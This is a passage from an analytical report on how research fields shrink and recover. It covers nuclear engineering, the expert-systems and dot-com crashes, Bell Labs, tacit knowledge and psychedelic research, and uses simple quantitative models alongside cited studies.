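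If they are right, a country can lose its nuclear industry for more than thirty years without losing the research field. But they were using Italy to argue for more university funding in Germany. They also give no counts of Italian students, professors or budgets, so we can't tell from their remark how much Italian research disappeared after 1987.

The United States and Germany each lost about half of their nuclear engineering programmes. In Germany this took seven years (1995–2002), while in the United States it took about fifteen (the mid-1980s to 2000). It would be tempting to conclude that a legal ending works twice as fast, but the countries differed in too many other ways:

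- Most of the measured German decline came before the phase-out agreement, and both countries had already stopped ordering reactors.
- The United States had a nuclear navy and weapons laboratories that needed specialists whatever happened to power plants. Germany had neither.
- American power plants had a long future and kept recruiting. German ones had closing dates, and their operators told a survey in 2000 that they expected to hire almost no graduates before 2010.
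- Public hostility to nuclear power helped to bring about the German law and probably also put students off.

Nuclear education was also declining in countries without a phase-out. Corradini and colleagues cite a study for the Nuclear Energy Agency from around 2000, which found that most of the 17 countries studied had fewer good university programmes than before. This suggests that the end of construction caused most of the early decline everywhere. The law probably had more effect later, when American enrolment recovered and German universities were still giving up professorships.

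### Did American rules freeze reactor design?

In *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (AI Impacts, 2023), Jeffrey Heninger argued more broadly that American regulation seems to have held back nuclear research around the world, and that countries building new plants still use designs from before 1970. His best examples are two reactors that China built long after work on similar ones had stopped elsewhere.

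The first is a molten-salt reactor, in which the fuel is dissolved in hot liquid salt instead of sealed in solid rods. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran one from 1965 to 1969 that produced 7 megawatts of heat. When Heninger wrote, more than half a century later, the only molten-salt reactor in the world was China's experimental TMSR-LF1, which is based on the Oak Ridge reactor and produces 2 megawatts.

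The second is a pebble-bed reactor, which holds its uranium in graphite balls and uses helium to carry away heat. Germany ran a demonstration reactor called the AVR from 1967 to 1988. China's HTR-PM, based on the AVR, began producing electricity in 2021.

These examples support the claim that reactor types are old, but they are poor evidence that American regulation is the reason. Oak Ridge shut down its molten-salt reactor in 1969, six years before the NRC existed and before safety rules multiplied in the 1970s. The AVR operated under German rules and ran for nine years after the Three Mile Island accident. Public spending on nuclear research in IEA countries was also rising while American regulators were tightening their rules.

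Heninger also switches between discussing a type of reactor and discussing a specific design. Most new plants cool the fuel with ordinary water, as plants did in the 1960s, but engineers have changed the designs of these reactors a great deal since then. The AP1000 reactors at Vogtle, for example, use a much later design, even though the type is old.

Another version of his argument is more plausible. Heninger points out that a few places produce most of the innovation in any industry, and that the work does not necessarily move elsewhere when one of them declines. The United States was the largest market for reactors. APS reports that once that market closed, American manufacturers had to look abroad for sales, and some stopped building reactors or cut back heavily. A company that cannot sell its existing reactor has little reason to spend billions on an unfamiliar one. Regulation contributed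 to this by raising costs, but weak demand for electricity also contributed, and the two Chinese reactors cannot be used to separate the two effects.

China's reactors are better evidence of how well the knowledge lasted. Researchers in another country could take up both designs after a gap of decades, so it had not disappeared. But they had to begin again on molten salt with a small experiment.

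### The revival and the shortage of engineers

Several governments have reversed their plans to give up nuclear power. Belgium's parliament repealed its 2003 phase-out law in May 2025, and the Netherlands now plans new reactors. *Entwicklungen und Bedarfe der Reaktorsicherheit* (2025), by Kompetenzverbund Kerntechnik, an alliance of German research institutes and companies, reports that Poland is preparing to build its first nuclear plants and that Denmark is consulting on whether to allow small ones.

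Many of the plans involve small modular reactors, which manufacturers hope to build largely in factories. Poland and the Czech Republic have signed contracts or chosen sites. Some projects revive neglected reactor types, including an experimental molten-salt reactor planned at a Swiss research institute and a lead-cooled prototype due in Belgium by 2035.

Technology companies seeking electricity for their data centres have backed similar designs. In October 2024 Google agreed to buy power from reactors that Kairos Power plans to build, which would use pebble fuel and a molten-salt coolant. Amazon invested the same month in X-energy, which is developing a helium-cooled pebble-bed reactor. These deals give the old ideas the prospective customers they lacked in the 1970s, although the planned reactors have yet to be built.

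ORISE warns that a shortage of young engineers threatens the revival. Only 454 Americans earned bachelor's degrees in nuclear engineering in 2022. According to a 2024 government employment report, 23% of nuclear workers were under 30, compared with 29% of other energy workers. But students who graduated in 2022 chose their subject around 2018, when the industry's prospects looked poor, so the degree count is weak evidence of how students are responding to the revival.

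Earlier warnings of a shortage of engineers are also a reason for some caution. In 2002 the Department of Energy said that demand for nuclear engineers was three times the supply, yet companies kept about 100 reactors running by retraining people from other fields, and they could do so again. Construction experience is harder to replace, as the inexperienced workforce at Vogtle found, and a university degree does not provide it.

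The shortage may matter most in safety assessment. The environment ministry's *Bedarfsanalyse für die Sicherheit kerntechnischer Einrichtungen* (BMU, 2020) reports that German regulators often have to hire people without nuclear training. In February 2026 three federal advisory commissions (SSK, RSK and ESK) warned in their first joint appeal, *Kompetenzen für Sicherheit und Fortschritt*, that Germany was losing its expertise in radiation protection, reactor safety and waste disposal. Scientists who ask for research money have an interest in sounding alarmed, but the alliance of institutes and companies describes a specific problem. The computer programs that German experts use to simulate accidents were written for familiar water-cooled reactors. Nobody has yet adapted and tested them for the new fuels and coolants, and there are few experimental results to test them against.

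## What did the expert-systems and dot-com crashes do to computing research?

Computing has lost much of its market twice, and both times its research survived better than its companies. When the market for expert systems collapsed in the late 1980s, research on artificial intelligence (AI) lost funding and prestige for more than a decade, but much of the work continued under other names. After the dot-com crash of 2000–2002, the number of American students choosing computer science halved, while the number of doctorates doubled. The most lasting loss was in telecommunications, where the big industrial laboratories shrank and never regained their old role.

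### Expert systems and the computers built for them

Expert systems relied on hand-written rules. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian of computing Thomas Haigh describes how developers wrote them. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist, such as a doctor who treated blood infections, and turned the answers into rules. A separate program, the inference engine, applied the rules to test cases. When it got a case wrong, the engineer traced the chain of rules that had caused the mistake and asked the specialist how to correct it. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, a pioneer of the method, maintained that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a professional's judgement.

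The most famous commercial example was XCON, which the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to turn customers' computer orders into instructions for its factories. The first version had 480 rules. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

Most AI researchers wrote programs in Lisp, a language that ran slowly on the ordinary computers of the time. Two companies that grew out of MIT, Symbolics and Lisp Machines, Inc., sold workstations with processors designed to run Lisp, and Texas Instruments and Xerox competed with them. These workstations were never common, and manufacturers had built perhaps 7,000 by 1988.

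*Implications for AI Research* (Senator 2026) puts investment in expert systems at about $1 billion in 1985 alone. One founder remembered about one new company appearing each week. Governments were spending heavily too. Japan had announced a "Fifth Generation" computing project, and Feigenbaum persuaded many Americans that it threatened their lead in computing. In 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a Strategic Computing Initiative and promised Congress self-driving military vehicles. The boom therefore depended on public money as well as sales, so the crash was less purely a commercial failure than people usually assume.

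### How the market failed

The companies that built computers specifically to run Lisp got into trouble first. Sun and Apollo sold general-purpose workstations to far more customers, so they could improve their machines faster and charge much less. Once these workstations ran Lisp well enough, few people needed a specialized machine. Lisp Machines, Inc. went bankrupt in 1987, and the original Symbolics company lasted until 1996.

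The software was harder to sell than its makers had expected. Many firms offered "shells", which were inference engines without any rules. Senator explains that writing the rules was most of the cost of an expert system, so customers wanted finished products for their own industries rather than shells. The systems were also brittle, meaning their answers became unreliable near the edge of what the rules covered. And the rules needed constant revision, so companies that had bought the software to replace scarce experts had to hire new ones, as Haigh points out. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, and few other companies could afford that.

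Senator's account of the four best-known software firms suggests a slow decline more than a sudden collapse. Carnegie Group survived until a British company bought it in 1998, and Inference Corporation survived until 1999. Teknowledge stopped operating between 2007 and 2010, and IntelliCorp sold its assets in 2019. These were the most successful firms, so many smaller ones probably closed much earlier. But a company could survive for years on its existing customers even after the market had failed.

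Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both began as disputed ideas in university and industrial laboratories, and start-ups sold both at about the same time. Database companies such as Oracle prospered, so a general slump in software sales is unlikely to explain why expert systems failed.

DARPA cut back during the same years. It gave up its flagship project, a driverless land vehicle, at the end of 1987 and shifted its computing research towards faster numerical calculation. Some of its AI projects had disappointed, though speech recognition had gone well, and the Reagan administration was cutting budgets. Expert systems could do less than their promoters had promised, which contributed to both DARPA's retreat and the fall in sales, but researchers who lost DARPA grants lost them because of a public agency's decision.

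### Attendance and money at the main AI association

The American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) ran the field's largest American conference. Buchanan (2005), its former treasurer, recalls in *Some Recollections about the Early Days of AAAI* that the boom brought in substantial income from trade shows and advertising. The table compares the accounts in AAAI (1988) and AAAI (1993). It gives the profit from each activity before subtracting the cost of running the association's office.

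| AAAI accounts | 1987 | 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Profit from tutorials | $594,000 | $87,000 |
| Profit from exhibits | $380,000 | $11,000 |
| Profit from memberships | $319,000 | $306,000 |
| Grants paid out | $166,000 | $202,000 |
| Savings at the end of the year | $4.4 million | $7.0 million |

Profit from exhibits fell by 97% in five years and profit from tutorials by 85%. According to the association's minutes for March 1993, exhibit revenue had "plummeted" because companies had turned to other areas. Profit from memberships barely fell, but the basic fee had risen from $25 to $40, and the minutes record two years of falling membership.

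Yet the association was richer in 1992 than in 1987 and gave away more money. It had invested its profits from the boom, and in 1988 its council decided to spend the interest on grants and scholarships in good years and on the office in bad ones. This protected some students and workshops from the crash, although $202,000 was tiny compared with what a government agency could spend.

In *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh reports that combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. That would make the contraction about 25 years long, but attendance is a poor measure of research here because most attendees were not researchers. About 5,600 people paid to attend the 1988 AAAI conference, and 96 companies exhibited there. Only 14% of the attendees described themselves as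 research scientists, and another 8% as deans, professors or teachers. Most of the rest were engineers, managers, programmers and consultants. When they stopped coming, attendance could fall by more than half even if no researchers left the field.

Paper counts from a smaller conference on AI systems in use show the fall in applied work. Senator counts 30 papers at the first meeting in 1989 and 16 in 1993, after which the number hardly changed until 1996. In 1993 the conference's chairman reported a significant drop in submissions. The organisers had begun advertising the conference to businesses as "Intelligent Systems at Work", leaving out the words "artificial intelligence".

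### Research under other names

In 1984 Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, described a worst case that some people were already calling the "AI Winter": companies would fail, funders would avoid AI, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. Most of this happened within five years.

The renaming makes the contraction difficult to measure. Programmers continued to automate decisions with hand-written rules in the 1990s, but they called the method "business logic". Such rules also became a feature of Oracle's databases and an important part of network security. Senator recalls that research proposals used terms such as "decision support" instead of AI. Haigh found that by 2010 the term "artificial intelligence" appeared less than a third as often in a large collection of English texts as it had at its peak. This decline is a good measure of AI's reputation, but it greatly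 exaggerates how much research stopped. Grant searches failed for the same reason once Kempner's researchers had removed "red flag" words from their applications.

Some research had never used the name AI. In the 1970s, IBM's speech recognition group began training its programs on large amounts of text, while most AI researchers were trying to write down rules of grammar. IBM did not classify the group's work as AI. By about 1992, similar statistical methods had become standard in language research. People who worked on neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting the strength of many simple connections, usually called their field machine learning or pattern recognition. They started their own conference in 1987, as expert systems were failing, and by the 2010s it was much larger than AAAI's conference.

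Haigh argues, plausibly, that the loss of faith in the old methods made room for new ones. The crash may have helped the new methods attract students and attention, but most of them are older than the crash. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist in Los Angeles, was already developing a way to reason with probabilities in the mid-1980s, and the paper that revived interest in training neural networks appeared in 1986.

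University teaching was more stable than the market. Haigh has seen no evidence that AI courses disappeared or that many established professors left the subject, and in 1991 the main American computing societies recommended that every computer science student learn some AI. But research grants became harder to win, which meant fewer jobs for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. Young researchers usually had to find another subject because, unlike tenured professors, they couldn't wait for funding to recover. It is unclear how many left for this reason, since someone who moved from expert systems to machine learning might have done so for the funding, for the better idea or for both.

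The slump was also not worldwide. Haigh notes that in South Korea, AI publications and funding rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

### Britain after the Lighthill report

British AI had suffered an earlier setback that did not involve a market. In 1972 the Science Research Council, the main public funder of university science in Britain, asked the mathematician James Lighthill to assess the field. The council published his report with replies from other scientists in *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

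According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), Lighthill thought that research on factory automation had brought real gains and that computers had helped psychologists and neurologists, but he was far more dismissive of AI as a subject in its own right. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, wrote in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill's report was meant to help the council decide which requests to support, and that Lighthill said he had no previous acquaintance with the subject.

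Lighthill's report was less independent than it looked. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found that the council, which was worried about costs, had given Lighthill an early indication of what it expected. Lighthill also believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems, so he was unlikely to be impressed by research with distant uses. The council might well have cut its support without the report, in which case the report partly served to justify the cuts.

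Historians often blame the report for a sharp slowdown in British AI. Only a few universities, including Edinburgh, kept substantial programmes. Geoffrey Hinton, who had studied AI at Edinburgh and later led the revival of neural networks, had trouble finding funding in Britain and moved to the United States. He then left for Canada, partly because he objected to American computer scientists working on missile defence.

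Some accounts describe a general "first AI winter" in the 1970s, which Senator dates from the middle of the decade to 1980. Haigh argues that it never happened, because membership of the main American computing society's AI group rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. Joining a society takes little commitment and is weak evidence about grants, and individual American projects did lose their funding, including a well-known robot project at the Stanford Research Institute. But the group's membership nearly tripled in five years, which is hard to reconcile with a general decline in the field. The British contraction was probably real and mostly confined to Britain.

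The British cuts that followed the Lighthill report differed from the failure of expert systems because a single funder made the decision for almost all British universities, and few British companies were ready to pay for the work instead. After 1987, American researchers could still apply to several agencies, and companies such as IBM and AT&T kept their own laboratories. The British cuts were easier to reverse in one respect, because a new government programme was enough. Britain started one, the Alvey programme, in 1983, about ten years after the report. It was meant to keep up with Japan and had little to do with Lighthill's objections to the science.

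### The dot-com crash

In the late 1990s, investors paid high prices for shares in internet companies that had never made a profit. The Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, peaked at just over 5,000 in March 2000. By October 2002 it had lost 78% of its value, and it did not return to its peak until 2015.

Venture capital, the money that specialised investors put into young companies, fell just as steeply. According to the National Venture Capital Association, American start-ups received about $105 billion in 2000 and about $20 billion in 2003, a fall of about four-fifths. *The AI Index 2018 Annual Report* (Shoham, Perrault and colleagues, 2018) attributes the rise in investment between 1997 and 2000 to the bubble. Investment in 2003 was close to its 1998 level and well above the roughly $8 billion that start-ups received in 1995, before the boom.

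Larger companies also cut back. According to Lataif's *What High Tech Has Wrought* (2003), capital spending's share of the American economy was 23% higher in 1998–2000 than at the start of the 1990s, and 18% higher than in 2003. By these figures, the share had fallen almost to its early-1990s level by 2003. Capital spending includes factories and vehicles as well as computers, so the swing in computing was probably larger.

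### Students, doctorates and research money

After the crash, the numbers of undergraduates and doctoral students moved in opposite directions, according to the Computing Research Association's Taulbee Survey of North American computing departments that award doctorates.

| Taulbee Survey | Earlier figure | Later figure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students newly choosing computer science | About 16,000 (autumn 2000) | About 7,900 (autumn 2007) | −50% |
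| Bachelor's degrees | About 14,200 (2003–04) | About 8,000 (2006–07) | −43% |
| Doctorates | About 850 (2001–02) | About 1,800 (2006–07) | Doubled |

Students began to avoid computing soon after the dot-com crash, but those already enrolled finished their degrees, so the number of graduates kept rising until 2004. Nuclear engineering degrees had lagged in the same way after reactor orders collapsed. Across all American colleges, the number of bachelor's degrees in computing did not return to its 2004 level until 2015.

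A doctorate in computer science takes about six years, which explains most of the odd timing in the last row. The students who finished in 2002 had started in the middle of the boom or just before it, when companies were drawing people away from research by offering large salaries to anyone who could program. Many of those who finished in 2007 had started in 2001, when the crash sent some people back to research because a doctoral place looked much better than the available jobs.

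The number of doctorates stayed near its new level into the 2010s despite the earlier shortage of undergraduates. American departments recruit many of their doctoral students from abroad, so they could fill places even when fewer Americans chose the subject.

The dot-com crash was probably not the only reason undergraduates left. Newspapers and politicians were warning that companies would move programming jobs to India, and a student choosing a degree in 2004 could easily have feared that more than another crash. The number of computing degrees had also fallen sharply before, from about 42,000 in 1986 to about 24,000 in 1994. It would be wrong to blame the AI winter for that earlier fall, even though expert systems failed in the same period, because AI was a small part of computing and many universities had been limiting admissions for lack of teachers.

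Computing enrolment is falling again. *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (Business Standard, October 2026) reports a drop of more than 12% among American undergraduates in autumn 2026. The drop did not follow a crash comparable to that of 2000. Journalists attribute it to AI and the loss of entry-level programming jobs.

Federal money for computing research rose during the dot-com crash. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for most federally funded computer science at American universities, increased its computing budget from about $480 million in 2001 to about $600 million in 2004. *Pentagon Redirects Its Research Dollars* (The New York Times, 2005) reported that DARPA's spending on computer science at universities fell from $214 million to $123 million over the same period. DARPA had shifted towards classified work and projects with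 quicker results. The attacks of September 2001 and the wars that followed explain this shift better than the stock market does. The NSF's increase was larger than DARPA's cut, but the researchers who lost DARPA funding did not necessarily receive the new NSF money.

Publication counts show no long slump either. Shoham and colleagues report that the number of computer science papers published each year grew sixfold between 1996 and 2017, an average of about 9% a year. That growth rules out a slump like the one in nuclear engineering, though it could hide a contraction of two or three years after 2000.

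### Bell Labs and telecommunications research

The crash was much harder on telecommunications. Telephone and internet companies had borrowed heavily to lay optical fibre because they expected traffic to grow even faster than it did. Several went bankrupt, including Global Crossing in January 2002 and WorldCom that July. The survivors stopped buying equipment, which hurt the manufacturers that paid for much of the industry's research.

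Lucent was the most important of these manufacturers. It owned Bell Labs, where scientists had invented the transistor and founded information theory. Lucent's shares fell from $84 in December 1999 to less than $1 in the autumn of 2002. The company employed well over 100,000 people at the height of the boom and about 35,000 by 2003, although some of those who left went with businesses that Lucent spun off.

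Bell Labs had been losing its special position since 1984, when the American government broke up AT&T, the telephone monopoly that had created it. Before then, telephone customers had in effect paid for the laboratory through their bills, and AT&T could wait decades for a discovery to become profitable because no competitor would profit from it first. After the breakup, AT&T kept Bell Labs, and the new regional telephone companies set up a joint laboratory called Bellcore. When AT&T split again in 1996, most of Bell Labs went to a new company, Lucent, and AT&T kept a smaller group of researchers. The regional companies sold Bellcore in 1997.

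In 2006 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, reported in *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research* that the industry had moved from long-term research towards small improvements that would bring quick returns. The committee mostly blamed the industry structure left by the breakup of AT&T. Telephone companies now relied on their suppliers for research, and suppliers in a competitive market could not keep the benefits of basic discoveries to themselves. The committee asked the government to create an agency to fund telecommunications research jointly with industry, but the government never did. The committee's chairman, Robert Lucky, had spent much of his career at Bell Labs, so he knew the subject well but may also have remembered the old system fondly.

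It is hard to separate the damage done by the 1984 breakup of AT&T from the damage done by the crash, but one project suggests that the breakup alone did not end exploratory research. From the mid-1980s, a Bell Labs group that came to include Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio taught neural networks to read handwritten digits, at a time when most computer scientists thought neural networks were a dead end. The laboratory also designed special chips for them, and by 1996 banks were using the technology to read cheques. But the project had practical uses from the start, since the Postal Service wanted to read ZIP codes, and it may have survived for that reason. A branch of physics with no likely customer would have been a harder test of whether exploratory research could survive the breakup.

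AT&T dismissed many of its researchers in early 2002. LeCun left that year and soon became a professor at New York University, so in his case the crash moved an important line of research from a company to a university. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton later shared computing's highest award for their work on neural networks.

Lucent, which owned Bell Labs, merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006, and two years later the merged company withdrew from basic physics. *Nature* reported that only four scientists were still working in the field at Bell Labs. Nokia took over the laboratory in 2016 and still runs it, mostly for research related to its own products.

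Google, Microsoft and other companies have since built large laboratories that study networks as well as AI, so American industry as a whole does plenty of computing research. But long-term research funded by telephone companies and their suppliers, which was the 2006 committee's concern, has not returned to its old scale in the United States. The breakup seems to best explain why it didn't come back, since the monopoly that had paid for it no longer existed. The crash better explains why so much of it disappeared within a few years.

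### Cheap fibre and the people who had joined the boom

The bankrupt companies left their cables in the ground. In 2002 telephone companies were using only a few per cent of the long-distance fibre in the United States, partly because engineers had learned to multiply the capacity of a single strand by sending many colours of light down it. The price of sending data fell sharply. In 2003 a group of American universities and research organisations formed National LambdaRail and used some of the spare fibre to build their own network. Google began buying unused fibre a few years later.

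Researchers therefore benefited from the losses of investors who had paid for the cables. How much they benefited is uncertain, because prices would have fallen anyway as the technology improved. Fibre is also unusually easy to reuse because it lasts for decades. The Lisp computers of the 1980s were not reused in this way, since cheaper machines had already overtaken them.

Skilled people can also move to other work, but their knowledge can go out of date. In *Technology Boom, Labor Reallocation, and Human Capital Depreciation*, Hombert and Matray (2021) used matched employer-employee records from France to follow skilled workers who started their careers in the late 1990s. A third of them joined the information and communication technology sector. These workers at first earned 5% more than similar people who had started elsewhere, but fifteen years later they earned 6% less.

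Hombert and Matray conclude that the gap arose because technical skills go out of date faster during a boom, so people who learned their trade in 1999 soon had skills in technology that was no longer used. The loss was concentrated in scientific and technical occupations. They found that neither job losses after the crash nor lasting weakness in the sector accounted for the gap. They also rejected the idea that the boom had attracted weaker workers, because it did not fit the spread of wages in the 2019 version of the study.

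The latest version of the study, *Innovation Booms, Easy Financing, and Human Capital Accumulation* (2026), adds that investors had put a disproportionate share of their money into the firms whose workers later lost the most productivity. If this is right, the boom caused some of the harm that people attribute to the crash, and a gentler end to the boom would not have prevented that harm.

The study measures wages, and most of the workers were not researchers, so it cannot show how much research France lost. A scientist who moves from a company to a university may also do better work for less pay. Still, the study is a reason to be careful about assuming that the staff of failed companies are as easy to reuse as their cables. LeCun could take his knowledge of neural networks to New York, where it became more valuable, but someone who had spent the same years learning to maintain Lisp computers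 had to start again.

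## Why do some contractions reverse while others last?

A field can recover quickly if the interruption is short enough for experienced people to stay and if one funder can restart the work without waiting for others to agree. Recovery can take decades once the people who could teach newcomers have left. Research on psychedelic drugs stopped in the United States in the 1970s and later revived under the same drug law, so the law can't have been the only obstacle.

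### How a field loses people and replaces them

Imagine a field of 1,000 researchers. Each year 8% of them retire or leave and 80 newcomers arrive, so the total stays the same. Then recruitment stops, while people go on leaving at the usual rate. After *t* years the number left is

$$N = 1000 \times 0.92^{t}$$

The numbers are an illustration and do not describe any real field.

| Years without newcomers | Researchers left | Researchers 8 years after recruitment resumes | Years from then until the field is back to 950 |
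|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 659 | 825 | About 23 |
| 10 | 434 | 710 | About 29 |
| 20 | 189 | 584 | About 33 |

Once 80 people a year start arriving again, the gap between the field's size and 1,000 shrinks by 8% a year, so half of it closes in about eight years, however long the interruption lasted. But after 20 years without newcomers, half the gap is about 400 people, and everyone who stayed has at least 20 years' experience. Many of them would be near retirement, so a real field would probably shrink faster towards the end of the interruption than this one does.

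The model assumes that 80 newcomers a year are ready to join as soon as the field can take them. But if each researcher can train only a limited number of students, recruitment depends on how many researchers remain. A field of 659 that recruited eight people for every 100 researchers would gain and lose about 53 a year, so it would never recover without outside help. American nuclear engineering partly fits this version of the model, since many of the departments that closed did not reopen when students returned. If the field of 659 could suddenly attract twice as many newcomers, or 160 a year, it would recover much faster and pass 1,000 in the fourth year.

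A shock can also make people leave faster. If 16% left each year instead of 8%, only 418 would remain after five years.

### The cost of changing topic

How fast researchers leave a field depends partly on how hard it is for them to switch topics. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) estimated this difficulty from scientists' responses to NIH grant competitions on narrow topics, such as brain tumours in children. Each competition offered roughly $2–3 million in total. Myers compared whether a scientist applied with how closely the topic matched their earlier work.

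Scientists mostly applied for money to do what they were already doing. Being in the top 1% for similarity between their past work and the grant's topic had about 100 times the effect on whether they applied as being at the 80th percentile, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020). Grant size mattered much less. Myers (2019), in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, estimates that a scientist would expect about $4 million to take on a project 30% different from their previous work, which is more than the NIH awards under any of its common grants.

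The difficulty of changing fields slows a contraction at first, because people would rather wait, relabel their work or find another funder than start again. It also slows the recovery, because scientists who have retrained would have to retrain again to return. A field that has been closed for a long time therefore has to rely on newcomers.

Myers also compared scientists who won these grants with scientists whose equally good proposals went unfunded because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the topic the NIH wanted, but both effects faded after four to five years. Scientists who change topic for money may therefore return to their earlier work when it runs out, which would help a field recover from a short funding restriction.

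The $4 million figure is probably more than it would take to move a scientist out of a banned field. The scientists Myers studied could turn down the new topic and keep their old one. A scientist who can't lawfully continue the old work might switch for an ordinary grant.

### Skills that nobody wrote down

Recruiting newcomers is not enough if nobody can teach them. Much scientific skill is tacit knowledge, which people cannot fully write down, so they learn it by practice or from one another. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, the world would in an important but qualified sense have "uninvented" the atomic bomb, because anyone who wanted one would have to repeat something like the original invention.

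Mackenzie and Spinardi's best evidence is how long it took to copy the first atomic bomb. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article about their research, describes the Soviet and British efforts. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design. Soviet scientists set out to copy it with Stalin's full support and needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. British scientists had worked on the original, yet Britain also took longer than the Americans and ended up with a noticeably different design.

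The Soviet delay can't be attributed to missing skill alone, because producing plutonium in a country ruined by war was itself a huge task. But the designers whom Mackenzie and Spinardi interviewed at the two American weapons laboratories insisted that their computer programs, some a million lines long, could not replace human judgement. By the mid-1990s the United States had no more than a few dozen fully experienced designers, and the number was falling fast.

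The copying attempts also suggest a limit to the damage done by losing tacit knowledge. The second team took about as long as the first, and Mackenzie and Spinardi accept that people willing to take short cuts could build a crude bomb fairly quickly. Losing tacit knowledge therefore means paying for much of the original work again. A government that badly wants the result will pay, as China did when it returned to molten-salt reactors, but a university department may not be able to afford it.

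Skills are only part of what keeps a field going. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that making disarmament hard to reverse would also require dismantling the materials and institutions behind the weapons and changing what people think the weapons mean.

### Waiting for a ruling

Uncertainty about the law can stop research even when everyone involved thinks the research is worthwhile. Suppose a laboratory is considering a project that costs 100 and will return 180 if it stays legal and nothing if it doesn't. A court or parliament will decide in a year, and the laboratory thinks there is a 60% chance it will allow the project.

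$$\text{start now} = 0.6 \times 180 - 100 = 8$$

$$\text{wait a year} = \frac{0.6 \times (180 - 100)}{1.1} \approx 44$$

Starting now is worth 8 on average, so the project is worth doing. But a laboratory that waits spends the 100 only if the decision is favourable, so waiting is worth about 44, even after a 10% discount for the year's delay. A pending law can therefore stop research that is both lawful and worthwhile, and if every laboratory reasons this way, the whole field pauses before anything is banned.

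With these costs and returns, the laboratory would start now only if it were about 93% sure of a favourable decision, or if there were a more than 80% chance that a rival would make the project worthless while it waited. Competition may be part of the reason that biologists raced to make insulin in the 1970s while Congress was still debating bills to regulate them.

This kind of chilling effect should end soon after a favourable decision, because the delayed projects are still worth starting. It lasts if the decision never comes, or takes so long that people leave. The European developers who blamed unclear law for cancelled crop projects faced a wait of about five years.

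Outside the case histories, the evidence for this mechanism is thin. The closest example is *Human hallucinogenic drug research in the United States* (1991), by a researcher who obtained federal permission to give people the hallucinogen DMT. The article describes "daunting regulatory hurdles" that had discouraged others from attempting such work, although it was legal. But the obstacle was a long application rather than a pending law, and a successful applicant can only guess how many people never applied.

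### What investors fund in a boom

A crash removes money from some kinds of research more than others. In *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) followed 12,285 American start-ups that received their first venture capital between 1985 and 2004. They ranked each quarter by how many start-ups received their first funding in it. A start-up first funded in a fairly quiet quarter (the 25th percentile) had a 20% chance of going bankrupt, compared with 35% for one first funded in a fairly busy quarter (the 75th percentile).

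Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf conclude that investors fund riskier and more original ideas in a boom. Among start-ups that eventually went public, those first funded in the busier quarter were worth about $54 million more on the day they did so. They also obtained more patents, and later patents cited theirs more often. These results held when the researchers left out the peak of the dot-com years. If investors had just become careless in the boom and backed bad companies, even the survivors should have done worse.

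Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf tested whether extra money leads venture capitalists to make riskier investments, or whether booms simply happen when risky new technologies become available. They looked at how much buyout funds had raised one to two years earlier. Buyout funds buy established companies, so their fundraising should have little to do with new inventions. But pension funds and university endowments often decide how much to invest in private companies of all kinds, so when buyout funds raise more, venture capitalists usually do too. When venture capitalists had extra money for this reason, even riskier investments followed. The test would fail if whatever attracts money to buyouts also predicts riskier inventions two years later, which seems unlikely.

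A crash therefore probably affects unusual ideas most, while investors keep funding safer ones. For the same reason, a long list of bankrupt companies is poor evidence that their research was bad. Some of the ideas may succeed when money returns, and it can return for reasons unrelated to the science, such as a pension fund's decision to take more risk. However, only the more experienced investors clearly had bigger successes in booms. Less experienced investors had the extra failures with little gain to offset them.

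### Changing a law and winning back investors

Ending a ban usually requires a majority of legislators to agree at the same time, while one investor can restart a project alone. Suppose a neglected field has 50 possible backers, each with a 5% chance of deciding to fund it in a given year. If they decide independently, there is a 92% chance that at least one will fund it that year. If 26 of the 50 had to agree in the same year, the chance would be practically zero.

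Investors depend on one another because a start-up usually needs several rounds of funding, so the first investor has to worry about whether anyone will pay for the next one. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf suggest that this worry eases when money is plentiful, which is one reason investors take more risks in a boom. After a crash the worry grows, and each investor may stay out because the others have.

Some legal restrictions are also easier to reverse than others. President Obama could lift the 2001 limit on stem cell funding without Congress, but Congress's ban on funding the creation of new cell lines remains in force. Officials can end a de facto moratorium by granting an approval. Researchers can sometimes work around a rule that is still in place, as Genentech's collaborators did by building the insulin gene from synthetic DNA.

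### Why research on LSD stopped

Psychedelic research is a good test of these mechanisms because it lost its supplier, much of its scientific support and its legal standing within a few years. Psychiatrists in the 1950s gave patients LSD to aid psychotherapy, mainly for alcoholism and what they then called neuroses. Canadian researchers gave it to a group of chronic alcoholics whom other treatments had failed, and reported that half improved. By 1976 American research had stopped.

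Much of the decline in research on psychedelic treatment came before the Controlled Substances Act of 1970, which put LSD and psilocybin, the active ingredient of "magic" mushrooms, in Schedule I, the strictest category. Advocates of the treatment usually blame President Nixon's "War on Drugs" for the decline. Oram (2016), in *Prohibited or regulated?*, used Food and Drug Administration files to show that the government never prohibited research on LSD.

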